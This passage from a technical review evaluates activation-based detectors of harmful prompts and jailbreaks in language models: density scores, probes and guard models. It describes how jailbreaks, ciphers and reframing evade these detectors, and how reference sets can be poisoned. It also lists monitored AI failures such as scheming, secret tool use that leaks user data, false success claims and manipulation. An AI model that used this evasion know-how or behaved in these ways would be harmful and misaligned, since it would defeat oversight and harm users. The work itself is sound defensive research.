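Gao and colleagues then mapped the hidden states of Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, for 32,507 prompts, using a method that tries to preserve the distances between points. The harmful prompts were plain requests that the model had refused, and the jailbreaks were successful attacks made with seven methods. Harmless and harmful prompts overlapped in most layers, while jailbreaks were mostly separate from the harmful prompts.

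Overlap on a map is weak evidence that two groups overlap in the full space. In the example with 4,096 dimensions, two random safe prompts are about 90.5 units apart. If harmful prompts are shifted 3 units along one axis, a safe and a harmful prompt are about 90.6 units apart. So a map based on distances would show a single cloud, even though the coordinate on the shifted axis separates the groups with an AUROC of 0.98.

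The separation of the jailbreaks has some support beyond the pictures. Gao and colleagues pushed the hidden states of refused requests in random directions and found that the model's defences weakened sharply beyond a certain distance. They also built a defence that changes each coordinate $x$ of a hidden state to

$$x' = \alpha\tanh\bigl(\beta(x-\mu)\bigr)+\mu ,$$

where $\mu$ is the layer's average coordinate and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are tuned constants. The function pulls extreme coordinates towards the average and leaves ordinary ones almost unchanged. With it, the model resisted more than 98% of attacks on average. Extreme coordinates therefore seem to help these jailbreaks succeed, at least in Vicuna, though the researchers tuned the constants and the choice of layers using known attacks.

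By contrast, the distance-based detector built by Chen and colleagues flagged none of the successful suffix attacks on Llama 3 and Qwen2. The two results don't directly conflict, because Chen and colleagues used hidden states from the end of the model's reply, while Gao and colleagues used those from the end of the prompt. But a developer can't assume that jailbreaks are outliers at every position.

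The position of a jailbreak prompt's hidden state also depends on the type of jailbreak. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, measured how adding a jailbreak to a harmful request changed the hidden state at the end of the instruction. In four chat models, the changes formed a separate cluster for each type of jailbreak, even for optimised nonsense suffixes, which were different for every request. Adding a jailbreak to a harmless question might well change the hidden state in the same direction, because most of the added text would be identical. The clusters are evidence about how a prompt was constructed, and they don't show whether the underlying request was harmful.

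### Harmless prompts on sensitive topics

A fairer test of harm compares harmful requests with harmless ones that resemble them. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) show in *What Intermediate Layers Know* how much this choice of harmless requests can change a result. They measure entropy rather than density. At each token of a prompt, they predict the next token from an intermediate hidden state and compute the prediction's entropy, which is high when many tokens seem possible. On two of the three models, their best score was the share of token-to-token steps at which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts for that model.

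The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The table shows this score's average AUROC for separating them from ordinary safe prompts and from the harmless prompts in JailbreakBench, which deal with sensitive subjects such as hazardous waste and expired visas.

| Model | Ordinary safe prompts | Harmless prompts on sensitive topics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
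| Qwen3 8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.759 | 0.436 |

Nikolenko and colleagues attribute the drop to overlap between the two groups, but overlap alone would only lower the AUROC to about 0.5. Against StrongREJECT on Llama, the AUROC was 0.090, so the harmless prompt had the more "harmful" entropy pattern in 91% of pairs. The score separated the two datasets quite well but in the wrong direction, probably because it reflected a difference in length or wording between them.

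The study also could have matched its harmful and harmless prompts more closely. JailbreakBench has harmful requests on the same topics as its harmless ones, but the study took its harmful prompts from other collections. Some labels are also debatable. One "harmless" prompt asks for an email requesting a user's login credentials, which many policies would forbid.

*Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) plots harmless prompts that a model is likely to refuse by mistake and finds that they lie near the border between the harmless and harmful regions. But its method selects prompts for being near that border, so the plot partly reflects the selection.

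### The same sentence with harmless content

*False Sense of Security* used GPT-4o to rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones with the same grammar and length, for example by turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. It then tested classifiers trained on the hidden states of harmful and harmless datasets. The classifiers were at least 98.6% accurate on the original data, but they labelled between 63% and 92% of the harmless rewrites as malicious.

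When GPT-4o paraphrased the rewrites of AdvBench and HarmBench to change their form, the classifiers' accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. On the original datasets, classifiers that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the hidden-state classifiers. The form of a request therefore strongly affects where its hidden state lies relative to those from other datasets.

These classifiers were trained on labelled examples that could be separated by form alone, so training didn't require them to distinguish bombs from bread. The experiment therefore doesn't show that hidden states lack information about harm. Fitting a density model to safe prompts doesn't require it to make that distinction either. The density model may flag even the harmless version of a request if its form is unusual in the reference set, and may miss the harmful version if the form is common.

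Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for directions shared by different kinds of harmful prompt. They recorded hidden states for 5,000 mathematics problems and for 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful collections, BeaverTails and ToxiGen. For each collection, they found the main directions that account for a chosen share of the total size of its hidden states. If the columns of $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ are two such sets of perpendicular unit directions, with $k_V$ and $k_W$ directions in each, their overlap is

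$$\frac{\|Q_V^\top Q_W\|_F^2}{\min(k_V,k_W)} .$$

The numerator is the sum of the squared entries of $Q_V^\top Q_W$. The overlap is 0 if the two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 if the smaller set lies within the space spanned by the larger. All the collections overlapped more than random directions would. Sometimes a harmful collection overlapped more with the mathematics problems than with the other harmful collection.

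This is evidence against a single set of directions reserved for harmful content. Harmful and harmless prompts could still occupy different positions, because two points can lie far apart along the same direction. Ponkshe and colleagues also measured activations at the last token the model generated, so the overlap partly reflects the model's replies.

Harmful and harmless prompts from the same source can form separate clusters. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) plots the last-layer activations of Llama 3 8B Instruct for 1,000 of each from WildJailbreak and finds distinct safe and unsafe regions. Using one source removes some differences in style, but the prompts may still differ in length or topic. Even if harmful prompts form a separate cluster, a model fitted to safe prompts may not assign them low density.

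### Which harmful requests have high density

The claim that harmful requests sit in high-density regions can mean two things. The weaker version is that many harmful requests are no more unusual than ordinary safe prompts, so a strict threshold misses them. The stronger version is that harmful requests are typically less unusual than safe prompts, which would push the detector's AUROC below 0.5.

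The weaker claim is well supported for plain requests from public benchmarks. The April study's safe-only score missed almost all of these requests at a 1% false positive rate. That score used a single angle, but the Gaussian mixture that Chen and colleagues fitted to full hidden states also missed many unsafe examples, even at a 5% false positive rate.

A Gaussian mixture on sentence vectors scored several sets of harmful requests as more likely than a broad mix of safe prompts, but there is no clear evidence of this for hidden states. When Chen and colleagues used the same kind of model on hidden states, they found unsafe text less likely than familiar safe text. The AUROCs below 0.5 in their later test came from unfamiliar harmless text, not from unsafe text that scored as likely.

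The hidden states of jailbreaks are neither always unusual nor always normal. Jailbreaks on Vicuna seem to lie in unusual regions, but a detector applied to the end of the reply classified suffix attacks on Llama 3 and Qwen2 as normal.

No published study appears to have fitted a density to the hidden states of safe prompts and then compared harmful and harmless requests matched in topic, length and format. The rewrites in *False Sense of Security* would allow a test with length and format held fixed. A developer could score each AdvBench request and its harmless rewrite with the same density model and count how often the harmful version is less likely. If harm had no effect on likelihood, the harmful version would be less likely in 50% of the 520 pairs, give or take about 4 percentage points. Matching the topic as well would require pairs such as a request for bomb-making instructions and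 a question about how disposal teams make a bomb safe.

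## The same activations scored with labelled harmful examples

A density detector could miss harmful requests for two reasons. The activations may not contain information about what makes a request harmful, or they may contain it in a form that barely changes their likelihood under a density fitted to safe prompts. If a detector trained on labelled examples succeeds on the same activations where the density detector fails, the activations do contain the information.

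### Two ways to use labels

A linear probe is the simplest labelled detector. It multiplies each coordinate of an activation $x$ by a weight, adds up the products and a constant $b$, and converts the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top x+b)}} .$$

Training usually adjusts the weights $w$ until the probabilities fit the labels. A cruder method sets $w$ to the average harmful activation minus the average safe one, so a prompt scores high if its activation lies far in the direction from the safe average to the harmful one.

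A developer can also fit one Gaussian to safe prompts and another to harmful ones, then score a new prompt by its squared Mahalanobis distance from the safe fit minus its squared distance from the harmful fit. This is relative Mahalanobis distance with harmful prompts as the background:

$$d_{\text{safe}}(x)^2-d_{\text{harm}}(x)^2 = 2\log\frac{p(x\mid\text{harmful})}{p(x\mid\text{safe})}+\log\frac{\det\Sigma_{\text{harm}}}{\det\Sigma_{\text{safe}}} .$$

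The last term is the same for every prompt, so this score ranks prompts in the same order as the likelihood ratio. If both Gaussians are correct, no other ranking is better, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Suppose the two covariances are equal and a prompt's activation has a squared distance of 60 from the safe fit and 44 from the harmful one. The harmful Gaussian's density at that activation is then $e^8$, or about 3,000, times the safe Gaussian's. A one-class detector uses only the distance from the safe fit, so it would give the same score to a harmless prompt equally far away in another direction.

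If the two Gaussians share a covariance matrix, the score reduces to a weighted sum of the coordinates, as shown earlier, so it is a linear probe. With separate covariances, the score can also use differences in spread, so it can detect the narrow harmful cluster that a linear probe would miss.

### One set of activations, with and without labels

Llorente-Saguer's April study computed both kinds of score from the same hidden states. It fitted the labelled scores to 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 safe instructions from Alpaca. The test set also included HarmBench, JailbreakBench and the harmless XSTest prompts, none of which were used for fitting. The figures for labelled scores are averages over 12 small models.

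| Score | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Scores fitted only to safe prompts | below 0.78 on every model | below 5% on every model |
| Angle from a direction chosen with labels | 0.962 | 61% |
| Difference between the two averages | 0.975 | 71% |
| Direction optimised to rank harmful prompts above safe ones | 0.982 | 80% |

The activations therefore contained information about whether a request was harmful, but the safe-only scores didn't capture it. Taking each coordinate's largest value over all tokens doesn't explain the labelled scores' success, because a labelled direction read from the last token of the chat-formatted prompt did even better on the four instruction-tuned models, with an average AUROC of 0.993 and recall of 91%.

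The safe-only scores in this study used a single direction or angle, but scoring with labelled harmful examples also worked better in the comparison by Chen and colleagues, whose Gaussian mixture used whole hidden states.

All three labelled scores have AUROCs above 0.96, but their recall differs by almost 20 percentage points. Recall also varies more than AUROC between two large safety classifiers tested on these prompts. ShieldGemma, which has nine billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.939 but caught only 30% of harmful requests at a 1% false positive rate. WildGuard, which has seven billion, had an AUROC of 0.998 and caught 99.6% at the same rate.

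Whether or not a detector is trained on labelled examples, it can only use the information about the text in the language model's activations. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect requests for help with biological weapons, then encoded the test conversations with five character-level ciphers. Llama 3.1 8B couldn't decode the ciphers, and the probe's AUROC was about 0.60. After the model was fine-tuned to decode them, the same probe reached about 0.99 without retraining.

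### Detectors that compare two classes

Of the methods that use labelled examples, the Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator (MLPM) is the most similar to a Mahalanobis detector. Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, average the last token's activations at every layer, separately for safe and harmful prompts. They then measure a new prompt's Mahalanobis distance to each average, using a shared covariance matrix, and convert the two distances at each layer into a probability of harm. As printed, their formula gives the more distant class the higher probability, presumably because a minus sign is missing. A final step learns a weight for each layer and drops layers that add little.

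MLPM's F1 score, averaged over eight test collections, was 88.3 out of 100 with Llama 8B and 90.2 with OLMo 2 7B. WildGuard, the best of five separate safety classifiers, scored 88.9. The comparison with Mistral 7B is the most informative because WildGuard is a version of Mistral fine-tuned on the same collection of labelled prompts that MLPM used. MLPM scored 87.6 with Mistral, about a point below WildGuard, using two averages and a covariance matrix at each layer instead of billions of fine-tuned parameters.

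So the Gaussian assumption can't be the main reason one-class Mahalanobis detectors miss harmful requests. MLPM makes the same assumption and differs mainly in having an average for harmful examples to compare with.

Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) present a detector called SIREN in *LLM Safety From Within*. For each layer, they average the activations over all tokens and train a linear probe on the averages, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero. SIREN keeps the coordinates with the largest weights, scales each layer's coordinates by how well that layer's probe performed, and feeds them all to a small neural network. It adds 14 million trainable parameters to a language model with four billion parameters.

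The researchers compared SIREN with guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to classify text as safe or harmful. Each guard model in the table was built from the same language model that supplied SIREN's activations. The figures are F1 scores averaged over seven benchmarks of prompts and replies.

| Language model | SIREN | Guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 85.6 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 85.7 | 70.7 |
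| Qwen3 4B | 86.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.3 | 77.0 |

This overstates SIREN's advantage, because SIREN was trained on other examples from the same seven benchmarks and could learn each benchmark's definition of harm. But SIREN also beat the guard models on Think, a set of reasoning traces it wasn't trained on. Its average lead there was 11.2 points for the models of about eight billion parameters. Ordinary language models therefore contain much of the information a safety classifier needs, without any safety fine-tuning of their weights.

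*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-Gaussian score while a model writes its reply. At each of eight selected layers, it fits a safe region to 8,000 harmless instructions and a harmful region to 10,000 malicious ones, with separate covariances. For each new token, it subtracts the squared distance to the harmful centre from the squared distance to the safe centre. It smooths this difference over recent tokens and averages it across layers. If the result stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, generation pauses and a language model judges whether the text is harmful.

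At the end of the prompt, jailbreaks often scored much like harmless requests. As the reply continued, the model's hidden states moved towards the harmful region. Vicuna 7B crossed the threshold almost immediately, while Llama 2 7B took more than 37 tokens. A comparison with the harmful region can detect this movement even if the hidden state stays at an ordinary distance from the safe centre, in which case a one-class detector would miss it.

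TrajGuard stopped 95% of attacks on average across 12 types of jailbreak, with a false positive rate below 1.5%. These figures reflect both the Gaussian score and the language model that reviews each alarm. The method needs thousands of labelled malicious instructions, and Liu and colleagues used jailbreaks to select the layers, although they call it "training-free".

### Is there a single direction for harm?

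Linear probes can detect harmful requests, but they may not all be finding a single quantity, harmfulness, that the language model computes. Llorente-Saguer tested this by using labelled examples to fit directions to the same chat-formatted prompts in two ways, one with each coordinate's largest value over the tokens and the other with the last token. At the same layer, the two directions were 73° apart on average.

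Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions are usually within 4° of a right angle, so an angle of 73° means that the directions are related, but only weakly. They could still rank prompts similarly. In the earlier example, the cloud of points has a standard deviation of 10 from east to west and 1 from north to south. If one score measures position along the east–west axis and another measures it along a line 73° away, their correlation is 0.95, because the points vary so much more from east to west that both scores depend mainly on east–west position. For this reason, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) argues that researchers should compare probes with a similarity measure that accounts for the data's covariance.

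Llorente-Saguer's other measurements suggest that the two directions overlap in what they detect. Each direction still had an AUROC of at least 0.90 on activations pooled by the other method. But neither pooling method depends on the other's direction. Removing the last-token direction from the activations changed the largest-value method's AUROC by no more than 0.02.

The last-token direction may partly measure refusal rather than harm. Researchers use the same procedure to find the direction that makes a model refuse, and Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states at the end of the whole input cluster by whether the model refuses. The largest-value direction seems to depend less on refusal, since its AUROCs in models that could no longer refuse were within 0.003 of those in the ordinary instruction-tuned versions.

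Llorente-Saguer also concludes that, for any one way of pooling, the harm signal is concentrated along a single direction, because removing the difference between the averages and fitting a new direction reduced the mean AUROC to 0.598 with the largest-value method and 0.780 with the last token. But much of this drop follows from arithmetic. Removing the difference gives the safe and harmful fitting examples the same average, so every linear score also has the same average for both groups. A linear probe would therefore do badly even if information about harm remained in other forms, such as a difference in spread.

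Different kinds of harm also produce different directions. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained a separate linear probe for each of 55 subcategories of harm, with high accuracy on both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B. Each probe learned from ten harmful prompts and ten from Alpaca, so it may have learned to recognise a topic rather than what makes a request on that topic harmful. The best activations to probe may also depend on the kind of harm. He and colleagues found that MLP outputs worked best for chemical weapons in all three of their models, while attention outputs worked best for biological weapons in two of them. The residual stream did worse in both areas.

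Fine-tuning can also change the direction. In three of four model families, a direction fitted to the base model worked almost as well on the instruction-tuned model. In Gemma 3, instruction tuning rotated the direction by 73°. At a 1% false positive rate, the base model's direction caught 18% of harmful requests on the tuned model, while a direction fitted to the tuned model caught 75%.

These results are more consistent with a model that represents many features correlated with harm than with one that has a single measure of harmfulness. A detector trained on labelled examples finds a combination of those features that works for its training data, pooling method and model version. Density methods therefore have no single "harm axis" that a developer could isolate once and then monitor for unusual values.

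### Vocabulary shared with experts

Labels show which prompts are harmful, but not why. If a technical term appears in 60% of harmful training conversations and 2% of harmless ones, its presence raises the odds of harm by a factor of 30. Among professional chemists, the term might appear in 60% of harmless conversations as well, in which case its presence doesn't change the odds. Each likelihood ratio is correct for its own population, but a probe trained on general users will raise false alarms on the chemists.

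He and colleagues studied this problem in streaming probes, which score a conversation token by token as the model writes. An earlier probe averaged its scores over windows of 16 tokens, and its training gave most weight to the highest-scoring windows, so a few alarming words could decide the result. The probe flagged harmless biology questions that contained sensitive terms, even though its training data included plenty of harmless scientific text.

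The revised training averages the eight highest-scoring windows equally and penalises uneven scores within harmless conversations, so that an isolated technical term can't dominate the score. AUROC rose from 0.974 to about 0.982, and recall at a 1% false positive rate improved by 36% over the earlier probe. But neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so all eight can contain the same alarming word.

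The revised probe still did worse on long professional conversations full of technical terms. It requires evidence from several places in the text, but these conversations use such terms throughout, much as a conversation about making a weapon would, so the requirement doesn't separate the two. Ordinary prompts can cause similar errors. In *False Sense of Security*, the classifiers trained on labelled examples flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts.

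A density fitted to general safe prompts would probably flag the chemists too, because their vocabulary is rare in its reference set. A developer could add chemists' conversations to that set, but this would make the whole region look normal, including any harmful requests there. With a probe, the developer can add the conversations to the training data as harmless examples, alongside harmful requests on the same subjects, so that training favours features that distinguish the two.

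### Harms missing from the training data

A detector trained on labelled examples learns only the differences that its harmful examples show. *False Sense of Security* trained classifiers on Alpaca and one of two harmful collections, BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions. The classifiers were at least 98.8% accurate on new prompts from the same sources. On harmful collections they had not seen, they detected between 0% and 31% of the requests in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43% of those in AdvBench. Using a larger language model didn't help, as the classifiers never detected more than 17% with Llama 3.1 70B.

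Llorente-Saguer's labelled directions transferred much better. Fitted to AdvBench, they separated HarmBench from Alpaca with an average AUROC of 0.961 and JailbreakBench from Alpaca with 0.962. Part of the difference may come from the measure. AUROC depends only on ranking, while recall can fall to zero if every score from a new source is below the old threshold. The training data probably matters too. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions and Alpaca mostly of instructions, so a classifier could learn that questions are harmful and then classify AdvBench's harmful instructions as harmless. The April study removed that shortcut by using instructions in both classes.

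The language models did far better than the classifiers. Three of the models, when asked directly whether each prompt was safe, correctly classified at least 96.5% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench and at least 99.8% of the safe prompts in Alpaca and Dolly. This shows that the models could identify harmful requests much more broadly than classifiers trained on one harmful collection. But the question may have led the models to work out the answer, so the result doesn't prove that the activations the classifiers used contained it.

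The strongest argument for one-class detectors is that probes depend on known harms. The 4,096-dimensional example shows when this argument holds. Suppose a probe has learned to detect harmful prompts shifted along one axis, and a new kind of harm is shifted along a different axis. The probe's AUROC on the new harm is 0.5, however large the shift. A density detector does hardly better when the shift is 3 units, but its AUROC reaches 0.98 when the shift is 17 units. Density can therefore catch harms that nobody has labelled, provided they make the hidden state very unusual. If the new harms resemble ordinary requests, neither detector works until someone supplies examples.

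## Density scores as a second alarm beside a safety classifier

A developer can pair a classifier trained on labelled harm with a density score. The classifier handles known harms, and the density score flags conversations unlike those in the reference set. Low likelihood then only has to show that a conversation is unfamiliar, not that it is harmful. But the density score is useful only if it catches harms that the classifier misses without raising too many false alarms. Feng and colleagues built a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) to test this.

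### Seven kinds of failure left out of training

Existing guard models were trained on so many kinds of harm that it is hard to find an unfamiliar kind to test them on. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard model on a narrow set of 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The prompts came from hh-rlhf. One language model wrote replies with a chosen degree of harmful intent, and another judged how harmful the replies were.

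The test sets contain seven kinds of failure that the training set leaves out. Four involve unfamiliar prompts:

- jailbreaks
- code with security holes
- false claims that a software tool worked when it had failed or didn't exist
- secret use of a tool, for example to send the user's data to a third party

The other three pair familiar prompts with unfamiliar replies: extreme flattery, subtle attempts to control the user, and "scheming", in which the assistant's written reasoning describes a hidden malicious plan.

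To check that these failures were new, Feng and colleagues had a language model search samples of the training data for each failure's defining trait. It found the trait in under 3% of the guard model's training conversations for six of the seven failures, and in 7.8% for controlling replies. The researchers attribute most of these matches to mistakes by that model.

The density model is a single Gaussian fitted to the safe training conversations. It uses the last token's activation at the guard model's final hidden layer, so it covers the assistant's reply as well as the prompt. The monitor adds the Mahalanobis distance $d(x)$ to the guard model's own score:

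$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, d(x).$$

Feng and colleagues used the largest weight $\lambda$ that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. They therefore needed labelled harmful examples to set $\lambda$, but none from the seven new kinds.

### What the second score added

The table shows recall at 1% false positives for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B. In the last column, perplexity replaces Mahalanobis distance and is measured by a language model fine-tuned on the safe conversations.

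| Unsafe conversations | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 61.1% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| Secret tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 45.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 58.6% |
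| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 87.8% | 88.1% |

Feng and colleagues report that Mahalanobis distance raised average recall from 38.8% to 44.8% across the familiar and new kinds together. Across the seven new kinds alone, recall rose from 31.3% to 38.1%.

Every reported result for Mahalanobis distance combines it with a guard model, so the benchmark doesn't show what the density score catches alone. The combination's 91.3% on familiar harm isn't evidence that familiar harm has low density, because the guard model already caught 90.8% without the density score and the choice of $\lambda$ ruled out any drop below that.

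The gain also depends on training the guard model on labelled data. With last-token activations from the original Gemma model instead, average recall on the seven new kinds of harm was only 32.1%. Training a guard model separates the activations of safe and unsafe conversations. A Gaussian fitted to the safe ones can then give new harms a low density partly because they resemble known harms, so the density score in MOOD doesn't measure novelty alone.

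Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a larger guard model, based on Qwen2.5 32B. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, with safe ones towards one end and unsafe ones towards the other. Flattery and controlling replies also lay near the line, while insecure code and the two kinds of tool deception lay further away. The researchers conclude that Mahalanobis distance helps most with the groups furthest from the line, but they judged this by the relative change in recall. Recall on insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%, an infinite relative increase, while recall on jailbreaks rose by more percentage points, from 32.0% to 54.2%.

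Adding the two scores may explain why detection of insecure code improved so little. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the alarm threshold is 3. A conversation with a guard score of −2 needs a distance above 50 to raise an alarm, but one with a guard score of −5 needs a distance above 80. The sum therefore makes an alarm less likely when the guard score is low. Separate thresholds would let the density score raise an alarm regardless of the guard score, but the false positives from both alarms together would have to stay within the 1% allowance.

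The benefit varied between models and thresholds. Across six guard models, adding Mahalanobis distance raised the reported average by 2.6 to 7.6 percentage points. For Gemma 2 9B, the gain reported in an appendix was 1.2 points at 0.5% false positives and 12.2 points at 2%. These figures are less certain, because the same appendix lists the combined average at 1% false positives as 43.1% instead of 44.8%. The guard model alone averaged 44.1% at 2% false positives, so adding the density score at 1% helped about as much as allowing twice as many false positives.

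A monitor that combined a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model with perplexity and Mahalanobis distance did slightly better than a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone.

Training on more varied data helped more. For each of the seven kinds, Feng and colleagues trained a guard model on the original data plus the other six kinds, then tested it on the one left out. With Gemma 2 9B, average recall was 52%, compared with 38% for the original guard model and Mahalanobis distance. Some of this came from similarities between the kinds, such as the two forms of tool deception, and recall on insecure code was only 1.9%. This training also requires a developer to think of six kinds of failure beforehand, which the density score does not.

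### Twenty conversations in Swahili

Most benchmarks of density detectors lack a control like MOOD's 500 harmless Swahili conversations. The monitor flagged 98.4% of these conversations when it used Mahalanobis distance, but only 10.9% when it used perplexity instead. Perplexity provided most of the extra recall with about a ninth of the false alarms on this control.

The number of extra false alarms depends on how much harmless traffic is unfamiliar. Suppose 100,000 conversations include 500 harmless ones in a language missing from the reference set and 100 failures of new kinds. At MOOD's average rates, adding Mahalanobis distance would catch about seven more failures and raise about 490 more false alarms.

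Most of these false alarms are easy to remove once someone has checked them: adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference set cut the rate to 7.6%. So few examples can have such a large effect because they change the covariance matrix. Suppose the reference set has $n$ conversations, and the centre of a new group is at Mahalanobis distance $d$ from the reference mean. Adding $m$ members of the group, with $m$ much smaller than $n$, increases the variance in the group's direction and reduces its squared distance to at most about

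$$\frac{d^2}{1+\dfrac{m}{n}\,d^2}.$$

With 40,000 reference conversations, adding 20 examples from a group centred at a distance of 100 reduces that distance to about 41. However far away the group starts, its new squared distance can't exceed about $n/m$, which is 40,000/20 = 2,000 here.

This formula doesn't depend on whether the added conversations are harmless. Feng and colleagues didn't test the harmful case, but it follows that adding a few harmful conversations of one kind by mistake would make others of that kind look normal too. The guard model might still catch them, but the density score would no longer help. This is a particular risk for a developer who regularly refits the density model to the traffic the monitor has let through. In MOOD, that traffic would include 98% of the insecure-code conversations.

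### Treating known attacks as familiar

*AdaptiveGuard* includes known harmful prompts in its reference as a second class, so its alarm means that a prompt is unlike both the safe prompts and the known harmful ones. Its classifier is a version of GPT-2, a small language model, trained on 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts in plain language.

Guard models can fail badly on new attacks, which is the reason for a separate novelty score. In a preliminary test, LlamaGuard 8B, a widely used guard model, blocked 72% of plain unsafe prompts. Rewriting the prompts with three jailbreak methods lowered that to 50%, 20% or 12%, depending on the method.

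The main test used 1,050 jailbreaks made with ten methods and 954 ordinary prompts, 640 of them unsafe. The novelty score caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of its alarms were for jailbreaks. That works out to about 33 false alarms, or 3.5% of the ordinary prompts, although the threshold was set at a level that only 1% of the training data exceeded.

Besides the two classes, the researchers trained the classifier on 17,176 other jailbreak prompts, using them as examples of unfamiliar input that it should respond to differently. The result therefore shows that training on some jailbreaks helped it recognise others. The plain-language training prompts were all under 100 characters, while many jailbreaks are long templates, so length alone could have separated many jailbreaks from plain-language prompts.

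One of the ten jailbreak methods translates the request into Zulu. The test had no harmless Zulu prompts, and the Swahili result in MOOD suggests that the detector might flag those too. *AdaptiveGuard* also retrains its classifier on flagged prompts. In the simulation, every prompt used for retraining was a correctly detected jailbreak, and the classifier reached its best performance on a new attack after a median of two updates. In live use, some flagged prompts would be harmless, and treating them as attacks would teach the classifier to block them.

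In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) extend the idea from two known classes to many. They define a source as one attack method used against one language model. They reduce hidden states to at most 32 dimensions, fit a Gaussian to each known source, and hold out some of each source's prompts for calibration. A new prompt's p-value for a source is roughly the share of these calibration prompts that are at least as far from the source's mean as the new prompt is. For example, if 3 of 199 calibration prompts are at least as far away, the p-value is $(1+3)/(199+1)=0.02$. This use of held-out examples is called conformal prediction.

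For each source, the detector averages $-\log p$ over the last ten prompts. It raises an alarm when the lowest of these averages stays above a threshold for three steps in a row. Prompts from a known source usually average about 1 for that source. If the averages are 1.1 for source A and 4.0 for source B, the prompts fit source A and there is no alarm. If they are 3.2 and 4.0, the prompts fit neither source well.

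Qian and colleagues tested this on four language models and eleven attack sources, leaving out one source at a time. Each stream of 1,000 prompts switched to the left-out source halfway through. The detector flagged the switch in 46% of streams, and a version that accumulated evidence over the whole stream flagged it in 65%. Neither raised a false alarm on any of 1,835 streams from a single known source. Attacks that resembled a known source were the hardest to detect. Across the eleven sources, detection correlated at 0.98 with distance from the nearest known source, measured by the average of $-\log p$.

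The two detectors also improved existing jailbreak defences. In a replay of recorded attacks, adding them helped the system stop 7 to 10 percentage points more of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. This assumes that sending a prompt for stricter review prevents the harm. Of every 100 additional prompts sent for review, five to eight would otherwise have been successful attacks.

All the prompts in these streams were attacks, so an unfamiliar prompt was always a new kind of attack. Harmless prompts don't fit any known attack source either, so in ordinary traffic they would probably raise the alarm too. A developer would first have to separate attacks from other prompts, which is the task the density score was supposed to help with.

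### Unusual framing and harmful goals

A density score can also measure how unusual one aspect of a prompt is. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani et al., 2026) distinguishes a prompt's goal (what the user wants) from its framing (how the request is presented). The paper's detector, FrameShield, detects unusual framing because many jailbreaks keep a harmful goal but change its framing.

To separate goal from framing, the researchers used GPT-4.1 to write prompts that combined the same goals with different framings and the same framings with different goals. They then trained a small network to turn each hidden state into a goal vector and a framing vector. Training moved goal vectors closer together when prompts shared a goal, and framing vectors closer together when prompts shared a framing.

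FrameShield fits a mean and covariance to the framing vectors of about 1,200 harmless prompts. Let $z_i$ be a new prompt's position along the $i$-th main direction of variation, measured in standard deviations from the mean. The alarm score is

$$s(x)=\sum_{i>r} z_i^2 ,$$

where the first $r$ directions account for 80% of the variation in harmless framing. The score is therefore the part of the squared Mahalanobis distance that comes from directions in which harmless framings vary least.

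In the main comparison, FrameShield was between 74% and 94% accurate on eight language models, while an earlier detector called JBShield was between 59% and 75% accurate. This version of FrameShield used both harmful and harmless prompts to choose a layer. A version that always used the last layer was between 58% and 82% accurate. The final density uses only harmless prompts, but both versions also need harmful prompts to train the separating network.

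The separation between goal and framing is only partial. With Llama 3 8B, differences in framing explained 22% of the variation in the framing vectors and differences in goal 18%, so FrameShield may also respond to unusual goals. If the separation were perfect, it would miss a harmful request made plainly and flag a harmless question presented like a jailbreak.

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) tests the same harmful goals with and without a jailbreak. Its detector measures how the last token's hidden state changes from each layer to the next, and flags a prompt if these changes are unusual compared with those for 200 clean examples. On four language models, it flagged 92% to 100% of prompts that used a well-known jailbreak template telling the model to act as an unrestricted AI. The table shows its results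 on plain harmful requests for three of the models.

| Language model | Plain harmful requests flagged | Clean prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 92% | 22% |

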